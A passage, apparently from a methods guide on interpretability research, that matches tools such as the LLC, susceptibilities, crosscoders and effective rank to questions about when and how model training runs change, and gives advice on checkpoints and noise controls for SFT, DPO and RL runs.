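| Did an RL agent trade a simple policy for a complex one? | LLC of the regret, in small environments | Environment and sampling settings |
| Which training examples affect a behaviour? | Susceptibilities | Sampling settings |
| Which features differ on either side of a known change? | Crosscoders | Texts and task |

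Researchers who don't know whether a run has stages should start with outputs and effective rank, because both can be measured at any checkpoint, even one that isn't at a minimum of the loss. They should measure effective rank separately on ordinary web text and on chat text, since SFT may change how a model represents the chat format long before it changes anything else. If either measure changes direction or jumps, they can rerun training, save more checkpoints around that point, and use local curvature to find which components changed. A crosscoder can then suggest what those components began to represent, and susceptibilities can suggest which examples were responsible.

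DPO and RL runs also need a noise control. Researchers can estimate each quantity several times at the same checkpoint with different texts or sampling seeds, then compare the spread of those estimates with the change between neighbouring checkpoints. For the LLC and susceptibilities, they should also measure how far the sampler moved the weights. If it moved them further than the whole run did, they need to keep the sampler closer to the checkpoint before they can tell when anything changed during the run.
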